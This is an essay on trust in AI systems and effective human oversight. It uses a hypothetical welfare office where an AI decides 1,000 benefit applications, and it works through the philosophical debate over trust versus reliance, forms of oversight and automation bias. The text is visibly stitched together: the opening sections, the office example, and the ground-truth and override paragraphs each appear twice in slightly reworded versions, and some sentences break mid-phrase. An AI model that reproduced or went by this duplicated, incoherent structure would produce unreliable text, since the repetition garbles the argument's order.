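# Trust in AI systems and the meaning of effective human oversight

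## Who trusts, who oversees, and why the two meet

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people watch what an AI system does and correct or stop it when it goes wrong. Laws and government policies now require it for many systems that affect people's lives, such as those that help decide who receives welfare benefits. The overseer also depends on the system to do work that she has no time to do or could not do as well. She will approve its errors if she trusts it too much, and reject good work along with the bad if she trusts it too little. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have written about this problem, but they do not all mean the same thing by "trust" or agree on when oversight is effective.

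### One office, a thousand decisions

In a hypothetical welfare office, an AI system approves or rejects 1,000 applications for a benefit. It gets 900 right and 100 wrong. A caseworker may override any of these decisions. Working alone, she would get 800 of the 1,000 right. The numbers are invented and stay fixed throughout, but the situation is realistic. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a guide to which systems count as high-risk under the European Union's AI Act, includes the example of a system that analyses a claim for unemployment benefit and recommends a decision to a case handler.

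The ground truth is whether each applicant really is entitled to the benefit. Counting right and wrong decisions requires knowing it. In the example it is given, but in a real office nobody knows it when deciding, and for some applications it may never become known. If an applicant is wrongly refused and does not appeal, the files will show an ordinary refusal.

An override is the caseworker's decision to reject or replace one of the system's outputs. Because each answer is yes or no, overriding a wrong output adds one correct decision, and overriding a right output removes one. If the caseworker never overrides, the office gets 900 decisions right. If she overrides whenever she disagrees with the system, every decision matches her own view, and the office gets 800 right. If she overrode only the 100 wrong outputs, the office would get all 1,000 right.

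But 100 overrides that all fell on right outputs would bring it down to 800, and a tally of overrides would look the same in both cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, suggests several figures by which an institution can track its own oversight. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives override frequency and error detection rate as examples. Only the error detection rate separates the two caseworkers, and nobody can calculate it without some access to the ground truth. (The example also counts every error as one, although a wrong no may leave a person without income and a wrong yes costs the office money.)

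Reliance means acting on a system's output, whatever one thinks of the system. The caseworker relies on it each time she lets a decision stand. She may do so because she trusts it, or because there are 200 more files on her desk. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* makes the same distinction with a medical example, in which a physician relies on a diagnostic system by accepting its predictions, whether or not trust is the reason.

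## Who trusts, who oversees, and why the two meet

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people watch an AI system and correct or stop it when it goes wrong. Laws and government policies now require it for many systems that affect people's lives, such as those that help decide who receives welfare benefits. The overseer also depends on the system to do work that she has no time to do or could not do as well. She will approve its errors if she trusts it too much, and reject good work along with the bad if she trusts it too little. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have all written about this difficulty, but they use "trust" to mean different things and disagree about when oversight counts as effective.

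### One office, a thousand decisions

Suppose an AI system in a welfare office approves or rejects 1,000 benefit applications and gets 900 right. A caseworker may override any of these decisions. Working alone on the same applications, she would get 800 right. The numbers are invented, but the situation is realistic. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a guide to which systems count as high-risk under the European Union's AI Act, includes the example of a system that analyses a claim for unemployment benefit and recommends a decision to a case handler.

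The ground truth is whether each applicant is really entitled to the benefit. Counting right and wrong decisions requires knowing it. It is given in the example, but in a real office nobody knows it for certain when making the decision, and some of it may never be discovered. If an applicant is wrongly refused and does not appeal, the files will show an ordinary refusal.

An override is the caseworker's decision to reject or replace one of the system's outputs. Because the answers are yes or no, each override either corrects a wrong output or makes a right one wrong, which raises or lowers the number of right decisions by one. If the caseworker never overrides, the office gets 900 decisions right. If she overrides whenever she disagrees with the system, every decision matches her own view, and the office gets 800 right. If she overrode only the 100 wrong outputs, the office would get all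 1,000 right.

But 100 overrides that all fell on right outputs would bring it down to 800, and a tally of overrides would look the same in both cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, has drawn up a list of controls with which those institutions can assess their own oversight. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives error detection rate and override frequency as examples of figures to track. Only the error detection rate separates the two caseworkers, and nobody can calculate it without some access to the ground truth. (The example also counts every error as one, although a wrong no may leave a person without income and a wrong yes costs the office money.)

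Reliance means acting on a system's output, whatever one thinks of the system. The caseworker relies on the system each time she lets a decision stand, whether because she trusts it or because there are 200 more files on her desk. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) draws the same distinction in a medical example, where a physician relies on an AI system by accepting its predictions and may or may not do so out of trust.

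Survey results also suggest that some people leave AI output unchecked for reasons other than trust. Researchers at Melbourne Business School, working with the consultancy KPMG, questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. According to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, only 46 per cent were willing to trust AI systems, while 66 per cent relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy. The second figure may describe only people who use AI at work, so subtracting the first from it would not show how many people relied on AI without trusting it.

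### Who trusts, and what they trust

Trust is an attitude towards a person or thing on which one depends, and trustworthiness is the property of that person or thing that makes the trust deserved. In *Who to Trust, How and Why*, Duenser and Douglas (2023) found that papers on AI ethics often use the two words interchangeably. They object because people may trust an untrustworthy system or fail to trust a trustworthy one. Trust is also specific to a task. In their example, one can trust a medical system to give accurate medical advice without trusting it on a point of law. Some philosophers hold that people can only rely on a machine, not trust it in the full sense.

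Even leaving that dispute aside, "trust in AI" is incomplete until we know who is trusting and what they are trusting. The benefits office has at least four parties, and they depend on different things.

The caseworker deals with individual outputs. She can compare a decision with the applicant's file, and over time she may learn where the system tends to make mistakes. Her trust in the system can differ from her trust in one output. She may know that the system is right nine times in ten and still find a particular refusal odd. Researchers have paid most attention to people in roughly her position. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (2022), a literature review, identifies users who knowingly work with an AI system as the dominant category among those whose trust is discussed.

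The welfare agency that deploys the system makes different choices: whether to buy it, how many caseworkers to keep and how long each may spend on a file. The agency seldom reviews individual outputs, so it has to trust the system as a whole, and usually the company that made it. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction for programming tools. A developer who relies on an AI agent can inspect, change or reject what it produces, while an organisation is concerned with governance, accountability and long-term effects.

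An agency can also lose the choice of whether to rely on an AI system. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a survey experiment, described to some respondents a welfare system in which layoffs had left so few officials that they could barely review or correct the AI's decisions. The scenario described the agency as "essentially forced to trust the AI". "Forced to rely on" would be more accurate, since the agency has to keep using the system whether or not it trusts it.

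The applicant depends on the system more than anyone else but sees the least of it. She receives one decision, may not know that a machine had any part in it, and cannot tell from that decision whether the system is right 90 per cent of the time or 60. She can, however, form a view of the welfare office, and perhaps of the rules that bind it.

The general public is further away still. *The Sanction of Authority* (2021) draws on sociological work on how people cope with large technical systems to argue that the public trusts or distrusts the institution around AI systems rather than assessing each system. That institution consists of the rules that developers and deployers must follow and the resources for enforcing them. On this view, the 46 per cent figure in the Melbourne survey reflects attitudes to AI and its setting in general, so it is poor evidence of how a caseworker will treat the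 next file.

One person can also trust some of these objects and not others. Duenser and Douglas note that someone may distrust a company but still use its product because the product has worked well so far, because she has confidence in the regulations it must meet, or because her employer gives her no alternative.

### What oversight is, and its usual forms

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, fixed criteria or the law call for it. Catching an error by chance therefore does not count. A clerk who happens to notice a strange letter before it is posted is not an overseer, because nobody gave her that role, trained her for it or set aside time for it. On this account,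 an overseer can intervene only if she understands enough to see that something is wrong and has enough control to do something about it.

Intervention can mean overriding a single output, halting the system, passing a case to a superior or having the system retrained. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives a similar definition of oversight, in which at least one human operator monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can step in.

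Oversight usually takes one of the forms below, here applied to the benefits office.

| Form | What the caseworker does | If she does nothing | What she can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each output | Signs every decision before it goes out | No decision goes out | The decision in front of her |
| Monitoring with power to intervene | Watches the decisions and stops those she doubts | The system's decision takes effect | The decision in front of her, if she is quick enough |
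| Review afterwards | Reads past decisions, or a sample of them | The decisions are already in effect | Mainly how the system decides in future |

Specialists call the first arrangement "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop". Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the image of a loop hides the person's causal role, which is what matters. When a person must approve each output, nothing passes without her, whereas a person who monitors can divert a process that otherwise runs by itself. The third column of the table applies their test.

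They also distinguish monitoring from later review by whether the overseer can act before a decision takes effect, however long she takes. If the office holds all its decisions until Friday so that the caseworker can go through the week's batch, she is still monitoring. The tutors in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) read records of students' conversations with an AI system and gave feedback on answers the students had already received, so they were doing later review. Baum and Laux add a further form, in which people set limits on a system in advance and revise them based on how it behaves. For instance, an office might bar the system from refusing anyone whose income records conflict.

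Each form of oversight has its own weakness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of every decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, which decays into rubber-stamping as volume grows. Monitoring is more efficient but requires vigilance that people find hard to sustain. Reviewing aggregate performance works for large numbers of decisions but reveals harm to individuals late. The EDPS checklist gives the example of sampling 10 per cent of decision logs. In the benefits office, a random tenth of the system's outputs would contain about 10 of the 100 errors, which is enough to estimate roughly how often the system fails but doesn't help the people affected by the other 90 errors.

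For this reason, organisations may combine the forms. Gaube and colleagues recommend at least three layers. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects the AI-generated report on one patient, a system designer watches for declining performance over many cases, and a compliance officer can order retraining when the system falls short of legal or contractual duties.

Writers disagree about whether a rubber stamp counts as oversight. Baum and Laux argue that it does not, because an overseer must be prepared for the task and in a position to reduce the risk substantially. On their view, a person who clicks "approve" on every file without judging it is not overseeing, even though each decision requires her approval. In more ordinary usage, "oversight" refers to the arrangement, whether or not it achieves anything. This usage has the advantage that we can describe oversight as failing.

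### The puzzle

Policy-makers want people to trust AI, because people who do not trust it will not use it. Article 1 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's published text, lists the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among the law's purposes. The AI HLEG, an expert group that advised the EU, had earlier written in its *Draft Ethics Guidelines* that people can fully benefit from AI only if they can trust it. In the United States, when the White House (2025) announced new policies on federal agencies' use of AI, one official complained of slow adoption and spoke of increasing public trust through the agencies' use of the technology.

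The same policies depend on people who doubt AI systems. OODA Loop's *White House Orders Federal Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption* reports that the American policy requires human oversight of "high-impact" AI. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The EDPS checklist calls for training against "excessive trust".

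Some of the conflict disappears when the parties are considered separately. An applicant can trust the welfare office while the caseworker doubts a particular refusal, and the applicant's trust may even rest on the belief that someone in the office is questioning decisions. That trust is justified only if the caseworker checks them properly. The EDPS warns that both deployers and the people affected may wrongly assume that human operators will catch every anomaly. In the benefits office, each party could end up relying on another to prevent mistakes. The agency might cut the time for each file because a caseworker is there to catch mistakes, the caseworker might let decisions stand because the agency chose the system with care, and the applicant might accept a refusal because a person was involved.

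Separating the parties does not help the caseworker. She has to let 900 decisions stand and reject 100, without knowing in advance which are which. Whether she can also trust the system depends on what trust means. If it means expecting the system to be right nine times in ten, she can trust it and keep looking for the errors. If it means no longer checking, she cannot both trust the system and oversee it, although policy aims for both.

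The overseer would get 900 decisions right by always trusting the system and 800 by always trusting her own judgement, so more doubt does not automatically make her a better overseer. Her doubts raise the total only if they lead her to override more wrong outputs than right ones. Suppose she corrects 50 of the system's 100 errors but overturns 20 correct decisions. The total rises to 930, more than she or the system would get right alone, but 70 people receive the wrong decision, including 20 who would have received the right one without her intervention. Whether this is effective oversight depends on how much error the office may tolerate, and, as Baum and Laux observe, there is no ground truth for "safe enough".

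## Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

Philosophers disagree about whether people can trust a machine, but they agree that people can rely on one. Ferrario (2025) points out in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that people rely in the same way on ticket sellers, microwave doors and the tide. On the standard view, trust is reliance plus a further factor. If only a person can supply that factor, the caseworker in the benefits office cannot trust the AI system, however often it is right.

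### What trust adds to reliance

The modern discussion of trust and reliance goes back to a 1986 article by Annette Baier. She took the possibility of betrayal as the sign of trust, and held that people can at most rely on objects. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, explains the distinction with a colleague who walks past a lecturer's door every day at five minutes to noon, so that she comes to rely on him as a signal that it is time to teach. If he doesn't pass one day, she may be disappointed, but she has no complaint against him. If he had promised to knock and then failed to, she would feel betrayed.

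For Baier, goodwill distinguishes trust from reliance. People who trust someone accept that he could harm them and count on his goodwill not to. Karen Jones described trust as optimism about another person's goodwill and competence, together with the expectation that the thought of someone counting on him will move him. Onora O'Neill objected that a patient may trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting goodwill from her. Richard Holton also objected that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good nature without trusting the victim.

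Holton thought that trust differs from reliance in the attitude of the person who trusts. She takes what he called the participant stance, in which people praise and blame one another, hold one another responsible and are ready to feel betrayed. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a paper on medical AI, uses this stance to separate trust from mere reliance. Holton also thought that people can decide to trust, as when someone falls backwards into her colleagues' arms before she knows that they will catch her. Katherine Hawley proposed instead that trusting someone means taking him to have a commitment and relying on him to meet it. The colleague who promised to knock had such a commitment, unlike the one who merely walked past.

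Suppose the caseworker asks a colleague to recheck a refusal. He agrees but doesn't do it, and a family goes without income. She can reasonably feel betrayed, and each account of trust explains why differently: he showed no goodwill, he was unmoved by her counting on him, he failed someone who was holding him responsible, or he broke a commitment. If the AI system wrongly refuses the same family, she may be angry, but it would be odd for her to resent the software. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) mentions gratitude as the feeling that goes with fulfilled trust, and nobody owes the system thanks for its 900 correct decisions either. The test is whether such feelings would be justified, so it doesn't matter that people sometimes get angry at their computers.

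### Ryan's argument

Ryan (2020) argues in *In AI We Trust* that AI is not the kind of thing anyone can trust, basing his argument on the difference between betrayal and disappointment. He was responding to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG), which asked in its 2019 guidelines for the technology itself to be trustworthy, as well as the people and organisations around it.

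Ryan sorts theories of trust into three families. On rational accounts, to trust someone is to predict that he will do what one needs, whatever his motive. On affective accounts, such as those of Baier and Jones, he must act from goodwill. On normative accounts, he must be answerable for doing what he ought to do. All three require confidence in the other party, a belief in his competence and some vulnerability to what he does. Ryan accepts that people can have all of this towards an AI system. His argument can be set out in four steps:

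1. Trust requires a trusted party that can act from goodwill or bear responsibility.
2. An AI system has no emotions and cannot bear responsibility.
3. That leaves only a prediction that the system will perform, and acting on such a prediction is reliance.
4. Calling this reliance "trust" shifts responsibility away from the people who develop and use AI.

Ryan concludes that policymakers should use the term "reliable AI" and reserve "trust" for people and organisations. He limits the argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, which would include the one in the benefits office.

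Ryan argues that trust requires goodwill or responsibility, using an example from Nancy Potter in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour and rely on it, but he could not betray them, because they never trusted him. A purely rational account would have to call their attitude trust, which Ryan thinks is a mistake. He also cites O'Neill's point that competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is, yet may reasonably differ over whether to trust that person. People even sign peace treaties with those who have broken their word before.

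These cases make it plausible that trust between people is more than prediction, but they do not show that only goodwill and responsibility could make up the difference. Nguyen's toddler eats whatever his father hands him. The child clearly trusts his father, but he need not have any idea of commitments or benevolence. Ferrario notes that every account of trust between people faces counterexamples, so anyone who applies one of these accounts to machines, Ryan as much as his opponents, needs to justify choosing it.

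Ryan's claim that AI lacks emotions and responsibility is harder to dispute, at least for narrow systems. He discusses a story by Herman Tavani about a robot chauffeur that refuses to drive through a red light although the owner's wife needs to get to hospital. Tavani judged that the robot had disappointed the owner but not betrayed him, since its programming left it no freedom to do otherwise. Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, replies to sceptics that AI systems have "derived intentionality", meaning that they take on aims from the people who design and use them, which may justify our expecting things of them. He adds that as people depend more on these systems, they become more likely to feel betrayed when the systems fail.

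Chen concedes that vulnerability is not enough for trust, because people are vulnerable to tornadoes but do not resent them. A borrowed aim gives the benefits system a standard it can fail to meet, but it does not enable the system to care about an applicant or answer for a wrongful refusal, so Ryan's premise still holds.

### Trust in a rope

The argument is weakest where it moves from "no goodwill and no responsibility" to "only reliance". Nguyen's best-known counterexample is a climbing rope. A beginner halfway up a wall already relies on the rope to save her life, but she may be unable to stop worrying even if she has read that modern ropes do not break in normal use. In one training method, climbers repeatedly jump off a little above their last anchor point until they are bored. By the end, the climber thinks about the route instead of the rope. She relied on the rope and had good evidence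 that it was safe from the start, so she must have gained something else.

Nguyen calls the new state an unquestioning attitude. In this sense, trusting something to do a task means not questioning that it will. Someone with this attitude is disposed to accept at once that the rope will hold and to turn aside questions about that. The attitude comes in degrees, and strong enough evidence can defeat it. After another driver hit his car head-on, Nguyen noticed that he had held the same attitude toward people. He relied on other drivers as much as before and thought no worse of their goodwill, but he could no longer drive without suspicion.

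Nguyen accepts Baier's test, which asks whether a thing can betray us, but disputes that it rules out objects such as ropes. People speak of being betrayed by the ground after an earthquake, or by their own memory when it fails. He argues that they do so because we build some things so closely into how we act and think that their failure is like the failure of a part of ourselves. A car whose steering suddenly fails provokes a sharper reaction than a collapsing bookshelf, which is only annoying. Defenders of the standard view can call talk of betrayal metaphorical, but Nguyen answers that even a metaphor needs an explanation, and that reliance cannot provide it, because we rely on the ground just as much after the earthquake as before.

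He describes one form of trust and leaves room for another that only people can receive. He does not claim that ropes deserve moral blame or that his account should replace the older ones. Ryan could therefore be right about goodwill and responsibility but wrong that only reliance remains, since the climber's attitude does change, whatever we call it.

### Trust in a thing that has a job to do

Other philosophers base trustworthiness on what a system is for. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, hold that an AI system is trustworthy if it meets the norms that come with its function. Ferrario describes a related "contractual" approach, derived from Hawley's work on commitment, in which the designers' specification plays the role that a promise plays between people. On this approach, a system deserves trust if and only if it performs as intended in the setting where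 people use it.

An account of trust based on function requires more than predictability. A benefits system that refused every applicant would be predictable, but it would not be trustworthy, because it would fail at its function. It is harder to say what the function requires. A system that gets 900 of 1,000 decisions right meets a specification of 85 per cent accuracy but falls short of one of 95 per cent. An agency might also have bought the system mainly to clear a backlog. We can use the account to judge whether a system meets a norm, but someone still has to choose the norm and defend it to the applicants.

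*Making Trust Safe for AI?* (Viehoff, 2023) summarises Philip Nickel's account of medical AI, which comes closer to the agent-centred view. On Nickel's account, we trust a system when we give it discretion over something that matters to us and expect it to serve its purpose, as we are entitled to. If it fails, we blame its designer. A doctor can therefore literally trust a diagnostic tool without supposing that the tool could feel guilty.

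Al, in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, also appeals to function, but he means the function of trust itself. He argues that using navigation apps and film recommendations without knowing how they work doesn't show that people trust them, because trust has a specific function that is absent between people and AI. Jones's later work suggests what that function could be. She describes a trustworthy person as someone who treats the fact that others are counting on her as a reason to act. If the caseworker tells a colleague that she is counting on him, he may take more care, whereas the system's next output will be the same whether she counts on it or not. This kind of argument has an advantage over Ryan's because it can be made without settling which inner states trust requires. It doesn't refute Nguyen's example of the climber, though, because her attitude has a different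 function, which is to free her to attend to the climb.

### Is the dispute about words?

Viehoff doubts that distinguishing two forms of trust is enough to reconcile the two sides, because their accounts classify the same cases differently. In a well-known example, the people of Königsberg set their day by the philosopher Immanuel Kant's regular walks. On the agent-centred view they relied on him without trusting him, whereas on Nguyen's view they trusted him once they stopped wondering whether he would come. Conversely, someone who trusts a friend's commitment but keeps checking whether he honours it trusts him on the agent-centred view but not on Nguyen's.

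Viehoff treats the question as one of conceptual engineering, which means choosing the concept that would serve us best. He argues that either concept would work if everyone in a community used and understood the same one, but that problems arise when people mix them. For example, a public authority might tell citizens that they can trust an AI system, meaning that it meets its specification, and citizens might take this to mean that someone has their interests at heart.

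Reviewing the dispute at the end of 2025, Ferrario found it "somewhat disheartening" that theorists were still arguing without consensus and that experiments had not produced a consistent body of evidence. He proposes to treat reliance as the basic relation and trust as a quantity that every instance of reliance has to some degree. Trust is greater when the user spends less effort on monitoring and when she expects to gain more from the system, an expectation that depends partly on her confidence in it. In his example, a lung specialist called Bob uses a diagnostic system as successfully as his colleagues do, but he keeps consulting the documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special interface. His colleagues spend less effort and so trust the system more.

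This approach avoids the question of whether machines have goodwill, and researchers can measure much of what they need. Its critics object to the starting point. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020), in *Trust does not need to be human*, argued that trust need not be limited to relations between humans. *Data over dialogue* replies that they gave no justification for redrawing the line between trust and reliance in terms of monitoring. Ferrario now argues that users expect reliance on AI to be appropriate, efficient and grounded in what the system can do, and that his concept of trust captures the efficiency.

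That explains why the quantity is useful, but not why it should be called trust. A caseworker with 200 files waiting may check very little even if she thinks poorly of the system. Her low confidence would lower her score on Ferrario's measure, but her lack of time would raise it, and a measure of trust should not rise because an office is short of staff. Ferrario admits that some scholars will always prefer a concept of trust modelled on relations between people, and that nobody has yet systematically tested the quantitative model.

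### What kind of mistake the overseer makes

The dispute matters most to the caseworker when something goes wrong, such as when she lets a wrongful refusal stand. If she only relied on the system, the obvious explanation is that she misjudged a probability. Perhaps she believed the system was right 99 times in 100, so she expected 10 errors among the 1,000 decisions when there were 100. Better information about the error rate would help her. *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024) defends this kind of remedy, arguing that communicating a system's reliability is enough for people to calibrate their use of it and that moral trust is unnecessary.

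She may, however, know the correct figure. If the file gives her no reason to doubt this particular decision, she is more likely to be right if she relies on a system that is right 90 per cent of the time than on her own judgement, which is right 80 per cent of the time. Suppose she lets the refusal stand and it turns out to be one of the 100 errors. She made no error of judgement and did not misplace her trust. She lacked information about the applicant, which advice to trust machines less would not have given her.

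Nguyen's account allows for a failure that a probability does not describe, in which someone knows how often a system errs but still accepts each output without question. Nguyen imagines a psychologist who studies how often memory fails and still never doubts her recollection of breakfast. Similarly, the caseworker knows that the system makes 100 errors in 1,000, but she misses a plain contradiction in the file in front of her because she has stopped asking whether individual decisions are right. Telling her the error rate again would change little, because she needs something that makes her question the particular file.

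On agent-centred accounts, trust in the system is misplaced for another reason. The caseworker might think the system would not refuse a family in need without good cause, as if it cared about them. She would then be wrong about what kind of thing it is, even if she estimated its accuracy perfectly. The remedy is to correct her understanding of the system.

An investigator who found only the signed refusal could not tell which of these explanations was correct, but they call for different remedies, and some reflect worse on the caseworker than others. An office that calls them all "over-trust" may retrain a caseworker who needed better evidence, or give accuracy figures to one who had stopped asking questions.

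Philosophers disagree about how far a track record can justify trust in a system when nobody can explain how it reaches its outputs. Baron holds that people can appropriately trust such a system if they have sound inductive grounds, while Fan holds that its opacity disqualifies it. Robertson (2025) examines their exchange in *AI, Trust and Reliability* and finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows. If Baron is right, the caseworker could be justified in trusting a system on its record alone, and an error would not by itself show that she had been wrong to trust it.

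### The machine or the people behind it

Ryan's final premise, that talk of trust shifts responsibility away from developers, is a claim about consequences. *Intentional machines*, a defence of trust in medical AI, usefully separates the claim that we cannot trust AI from the claim that we should not. The two may look inconsistent, since warning people against something impossible seems pointless. Ryan can answer that people often misplace trust, for instance in deceivers, and that anyone who trusts an AI system does the same.

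Ryan has good grounds for insisting on human responsibility. Some writers argue that no one can fairly be blamed for a system that learns and acts beyond its makers' control. Ryan replies that a car manufacturer could not excuse itself from a crash by pointing to its software's autonomy, and an applicant wrongly refused by the benefits system could make the same reply. But it doesn't follow that using the word "trust" shifts blame away from the makers. Nickel applies the word to the system and still blames the designer. Ryan argues from principle and offers no evidence that people who say they trust a system blame its makers less, so his last premise remains a plausible worry.

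Ryan recommends directing trust at the organisation. Users of the auction site eBay rely on its software, he argues, but they trust the company to protect them from fraud. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg similarly holds that the betrayal people feel when a phone breaks is aimed at the manufacturer. This seems right for an applicant, who can ask whether the welfare office has committed to correcting errors and whether it keeps that commitment. The agency, too, can hold the vendor to account if the vendor promised 99 per cent accuracy knowing that the true figure was 90. In that case the caseworker's wrong estimate resulted from deception, and it would be unfair to treat it simply as her misjudgement.

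Trust in people, however, is not enough for the caseworker's next decision. Nguyen points out that a climber with an old rope needs to know whether it will still hold, which she cannot learn from the manufacturer's good intentions. He adds that the makers of machine-learning systems often do not understand how their products work. An honest vendor can sell a system that fails on applicants with unusual income records, so the caseworker has to judge the output even if she trusts the vendor.

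Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026) propose treating trustworthiness as a property of a network in which people still play a fundamental part, not of the artefact alone. This fits the benefits office, where the quality of a decision depends on the software, the data, the agency's rules and the caseworker. But it also makes it harder to tell who failed. An applicant who gets a bad decision still needs to know whether to complain about the vendor, the agency or the official who signed the letter.

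Viehoff raises a problem for those who would reserve trust for people. If a machine is not the sort of thing we can trust, we cannot distrust it either, and he thinks critics of machine trust have overlooked this loss. Chen mentions algorithms that courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend and that were biased against marginalised groups. He sees value in distrust as a default where AI worsens injustice of this kind. Ryan could say that such a tool is unreliable and its makers untrustworthy, which covers most of what a critic needs. But the official who has to use the tool also needs an attitude that keeps her questioning it, and calling the tool unreliable only describes it.

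The meaning of a rule against excessive trust, such as the one in the EDPS checklist, also depends on the concept of trust. For Ryan, any trust in the machine is too much, because all of it is misplaced. If trust is an unquestioning attitude or a degree of confidence, a caseworker could trust the machine too little as well as too much.

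## Whether a person can trust a system and still check it

A rule against excessive trust assumes that an overseer can trust a system to some degree and still do her job. The following argument denies this:

1. To trust a system is to refrain from checking it.
2. Effective oversight requires checking the system.
3. So an effective overseer does not trust the system she oversees.

### Trust as doing without supervision

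Taddeo, in *Trusting Digital Technologies Correctly*, gives an example that supports the first premise. Alice tells Bob that the grocery shop down the road is closed, and Bob, who trusts her, starts looking for another shop without checking for himself or asking Alice how she knows. For Taddeo, trust is a property that changes how people communicate or delegate, and it is characterized by "delegation without supervision". Societies also need trust for this reason, because people who had to supervise every doctor, teacher and driver would have little time for their own work.

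Trusting a technology saves the work of supervising it, but this also makes trust risky. Taddeo points out that supervising every run of an algorithm would take so long that nobody could use it, while a complete lack of supervision endangers people's safety and rights. Her example is COMPAS, a program used in the United States to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had wrongly rated 45 per cent of black defendants as higher risk, against 23 per cent of white defendants. Taddeo calls the habit "trust and forget", because people stop noticing the technology until something goes badly wrong. She wants legal and social norms to counter it, including a requirement of meaningful human oversight. She accepts that oversight limits trust, but thinks a society needs some of each.

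*In AI We Trust Incrementally* (Ferrario, Loi and Viganò, 2019) defines simple trust as the willingness to rely on someone or something without checking. The paper's term for checking is "control", defined as gathering or processing further information about whether the person or thing is reliable. Reflective trust is the belief that the person or thing is trustworthy, meaning that it has properties that give one good reason to rely on it without control. A person can have either kind of trust without the other, as the table shows for the caseworker.

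| | She lets decisions stand unchecked | She checks them |
|---|---|---|
| **She believes the system is trustworthy** | "Paradigmatic" trust, the complete form | "Deviant" reflective trust: she checks although she sees good reason not to |
| **She does not believe it** | "Deviant" simple trust, perhaps for lack of time | No trust |

A person who checks a system can still trust it in one sense, because she can believe it is trustworthy, but her checking conflicts with that belief. Ferrario and colleagues illustrate this with two co-workers from countries that have been at war. Each concludes that the other is trustworthy, but neither can overcome an instinctive suspicion. Their situation is a poor model for an overseer, who should have a reason for checking.

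The caseworker does have a reason to check. She may believe that the system is right nine times in ten and still think that one error in ten is too many to leave unchecked. In the terms of the table she has no trust, although many people would say that she trusts the system fairly well. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (Peters and Visser, 2023) quotes a definition from organisational psychology by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, in which trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". By this definition, someone who would accept the risk even if she could not monitor the system can monitor it and still trust it. The first premise is therefore true on some definitions of trust and false on others. The argument cannot show that every kind of trust is incompatible with oversight, though it remains a problem for the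 kind that consists in not checking.

### Trusting in part, by role or after a test

One reply is that trust is specific to a task, so the caseworker could trust the system with ordinary files and check those with irregular income records. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 files are of this kind and contain 80 of the 100 errors. By checking only these, she would cover four fifths of the errors with a fifth of the work. Trust also comes in degrees, and Nguyen adds that a person can briefly question something without losing her trust in it.

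This reply shows that one person can both trust and check the same system, but on different files or at different moments. The 20 errors in the ordinary files go out unseen because she trusts the system there and doesn't oversee it. She also has to know where errors tend to occur, which she can learn only if someone has checked some ordinary files too.

The caseworker might instead open every file only because her job requires it, while expecting to find nothing wrong, just as an accountant can audit a colleague's books without suspecting him of anything. If trust is an expectation, she trusts the system while she checks it, but if trust means not checking, she doesn't trust it, whatever her reason for checking.

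It is less clear that such a check would catch errors. The caseworker's role can require her to look at a file, but she may keep her unquestioning attitude as she does so. She might compare the names, see that every box has an entry and sign, without ever asking whether the decision is right. Psychologists have studied this risk in experiments on complacency.

Checking can also come first and justify later trust. Ferrario and colleagues describe a project manager who trusts a consultant after her company has spent time evaluating his team. This fits their definition, which rules out only further control once trust begins. The caseworker could compare the system's early decisions with the ground truth, where it is known. If she found few errors, she could stop checking, and her trust would be based on evidence.

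But the evidence can go out of date. Developers often retrain AI systems on new data, so the same applicant might receive a different answer a few months later. Ferrario and colleagues suggest that no program that learns can be as trustworthy as one that doesn't, unless someone sufficiently controls the learning. The caseworker or someone else would have to retest the system periodically, even when nothing seems wrong.

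These replies narrow the original conclusion. An overseer cannot examine an output and leave it unquestioned at the same time, but she can still expect it to be right, trust the system on other files, or stop checking for a while after a successful test.

### Vigilance and healthy distrust

Someone who has stopped questioning a system still needs a way to know when to start again. *Caveat Usor*, a paper on trust in AI, proposes that trust should always come with epistemic vigilance, a disposition to temporarily suspend one's unquestioning attitude when signs of malfunction appear. A vigilant user does not actively search for these signs because, on this account, searching would be incompatible with trust.

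Vigilance may be enough for an ordinary user, but an overseer also has to search for errors unless wrong outputs look wrong. If the system reads a monthly income of 900 euros as 9,000, the caseworker may notice the odd figure. But if it wrongly treats an applicant's lodger as her partner, the refusal may look like any other, and nothing prompts the caseworker to investigate.

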